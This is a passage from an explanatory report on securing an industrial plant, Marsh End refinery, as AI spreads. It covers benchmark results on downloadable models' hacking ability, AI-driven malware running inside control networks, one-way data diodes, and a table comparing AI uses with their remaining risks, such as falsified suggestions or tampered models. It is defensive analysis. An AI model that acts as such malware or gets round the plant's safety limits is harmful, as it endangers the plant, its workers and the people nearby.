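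The attacker would also need a model that runs without its maker's servers. AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones on hacking tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. That comparison did not show whether downloadable models would match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In *PLCBench*, the two models from Chinese companies that usually publish their models for download, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7, succeeded in 14 of 96 runs.

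If such malware became practical, an outward diode would no longer slow the attack once it was inside. A relief valve and a switch that physically breaks the write circuit would still work as before, because neither depends on where the attacker's decisions are made. Ordinary plant workstations might be too slow to run a capable model, but a refinery that installed an AI server on its control network would provide the hardware the malware needs.

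### Operators want AI too

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* mentions advanced AI as one of the developments making attackers more capable. Many companies also want to use AI in ways that add connections to their plants.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that industrial companies are moving AI from supporting roles into direct control of equipment. Some are exploring AI agents for batteries, wind farms and mines. Lee, who runs Dragos, says pressure from boards and investors is shortening tests and reducing scrutiny of new vendors. He recommends monitoring for industrial networks, which Dragos sells, but his concern about rushed testing applies whichever product a plant buys.

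The table shows how an outward diode would affect some uses of AI at Marsh End.

| Use of AI | Effect of an outward diode | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An outside AI predicts compressor wear from the historian's copy | Allowed | Wrong or falsified predictions |
| An outside AI suggests a new target and an operator types it in | Allowed | The operator stops checking |
| An outside AI changes the target itself | Blocked | Someone adds a second link to allow it |
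| A vendor's AI agent logs in to adjust the compressor | Blocked | Someone reconnects the old modem line |
| An AI inside the control network changes the target | No effect | Errors, or tampering before installation |

Predictive maintenance loses very little when data can only leave through a diode. The data reaches the outside AI within seconds, and someone can telephone the plant to warn that a bearing will fail next month. Continuous adjustment is much harder. If the AI suggested a new target every five minutes, operators would have to type 96 numbers in an eight-hour shift. They would probably stop checking them, and a falsified suggestion could then reach the process almost as if the diode were not there. Marsh End could limit advice to a few changes a day and have the controller reject any target outside a safe range.

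The refinery could run the AI inside the control network to make faster adjustments. This needs no inward link, but someone has to bring in the model and its updates, and engineers cannot read billions of parameters to check for tampering. The safety controller should therefore keep its own sensors and limits and accept no commands from the AI. Remote operation would need an inward path, as it does for advanced reactors.

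Data that leaves an isolated network safely can still help an attacker later. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the security company Kaspersky believes that industrial firms are giving public AI models details of their technical problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. That is a prediction, but Marsh End can reduce the risk by controlling which measurements its analysts may share.

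Lee also advises companies to make sure they can run without AI, in case a vendor fails or withdraws its product. This is easier when the AI is outside the control network, receives data through an outward diode, and only gives advice. If the vendor closed overnight, Marsh End would lose its maintenance forecasts, but the refinery would keep running.
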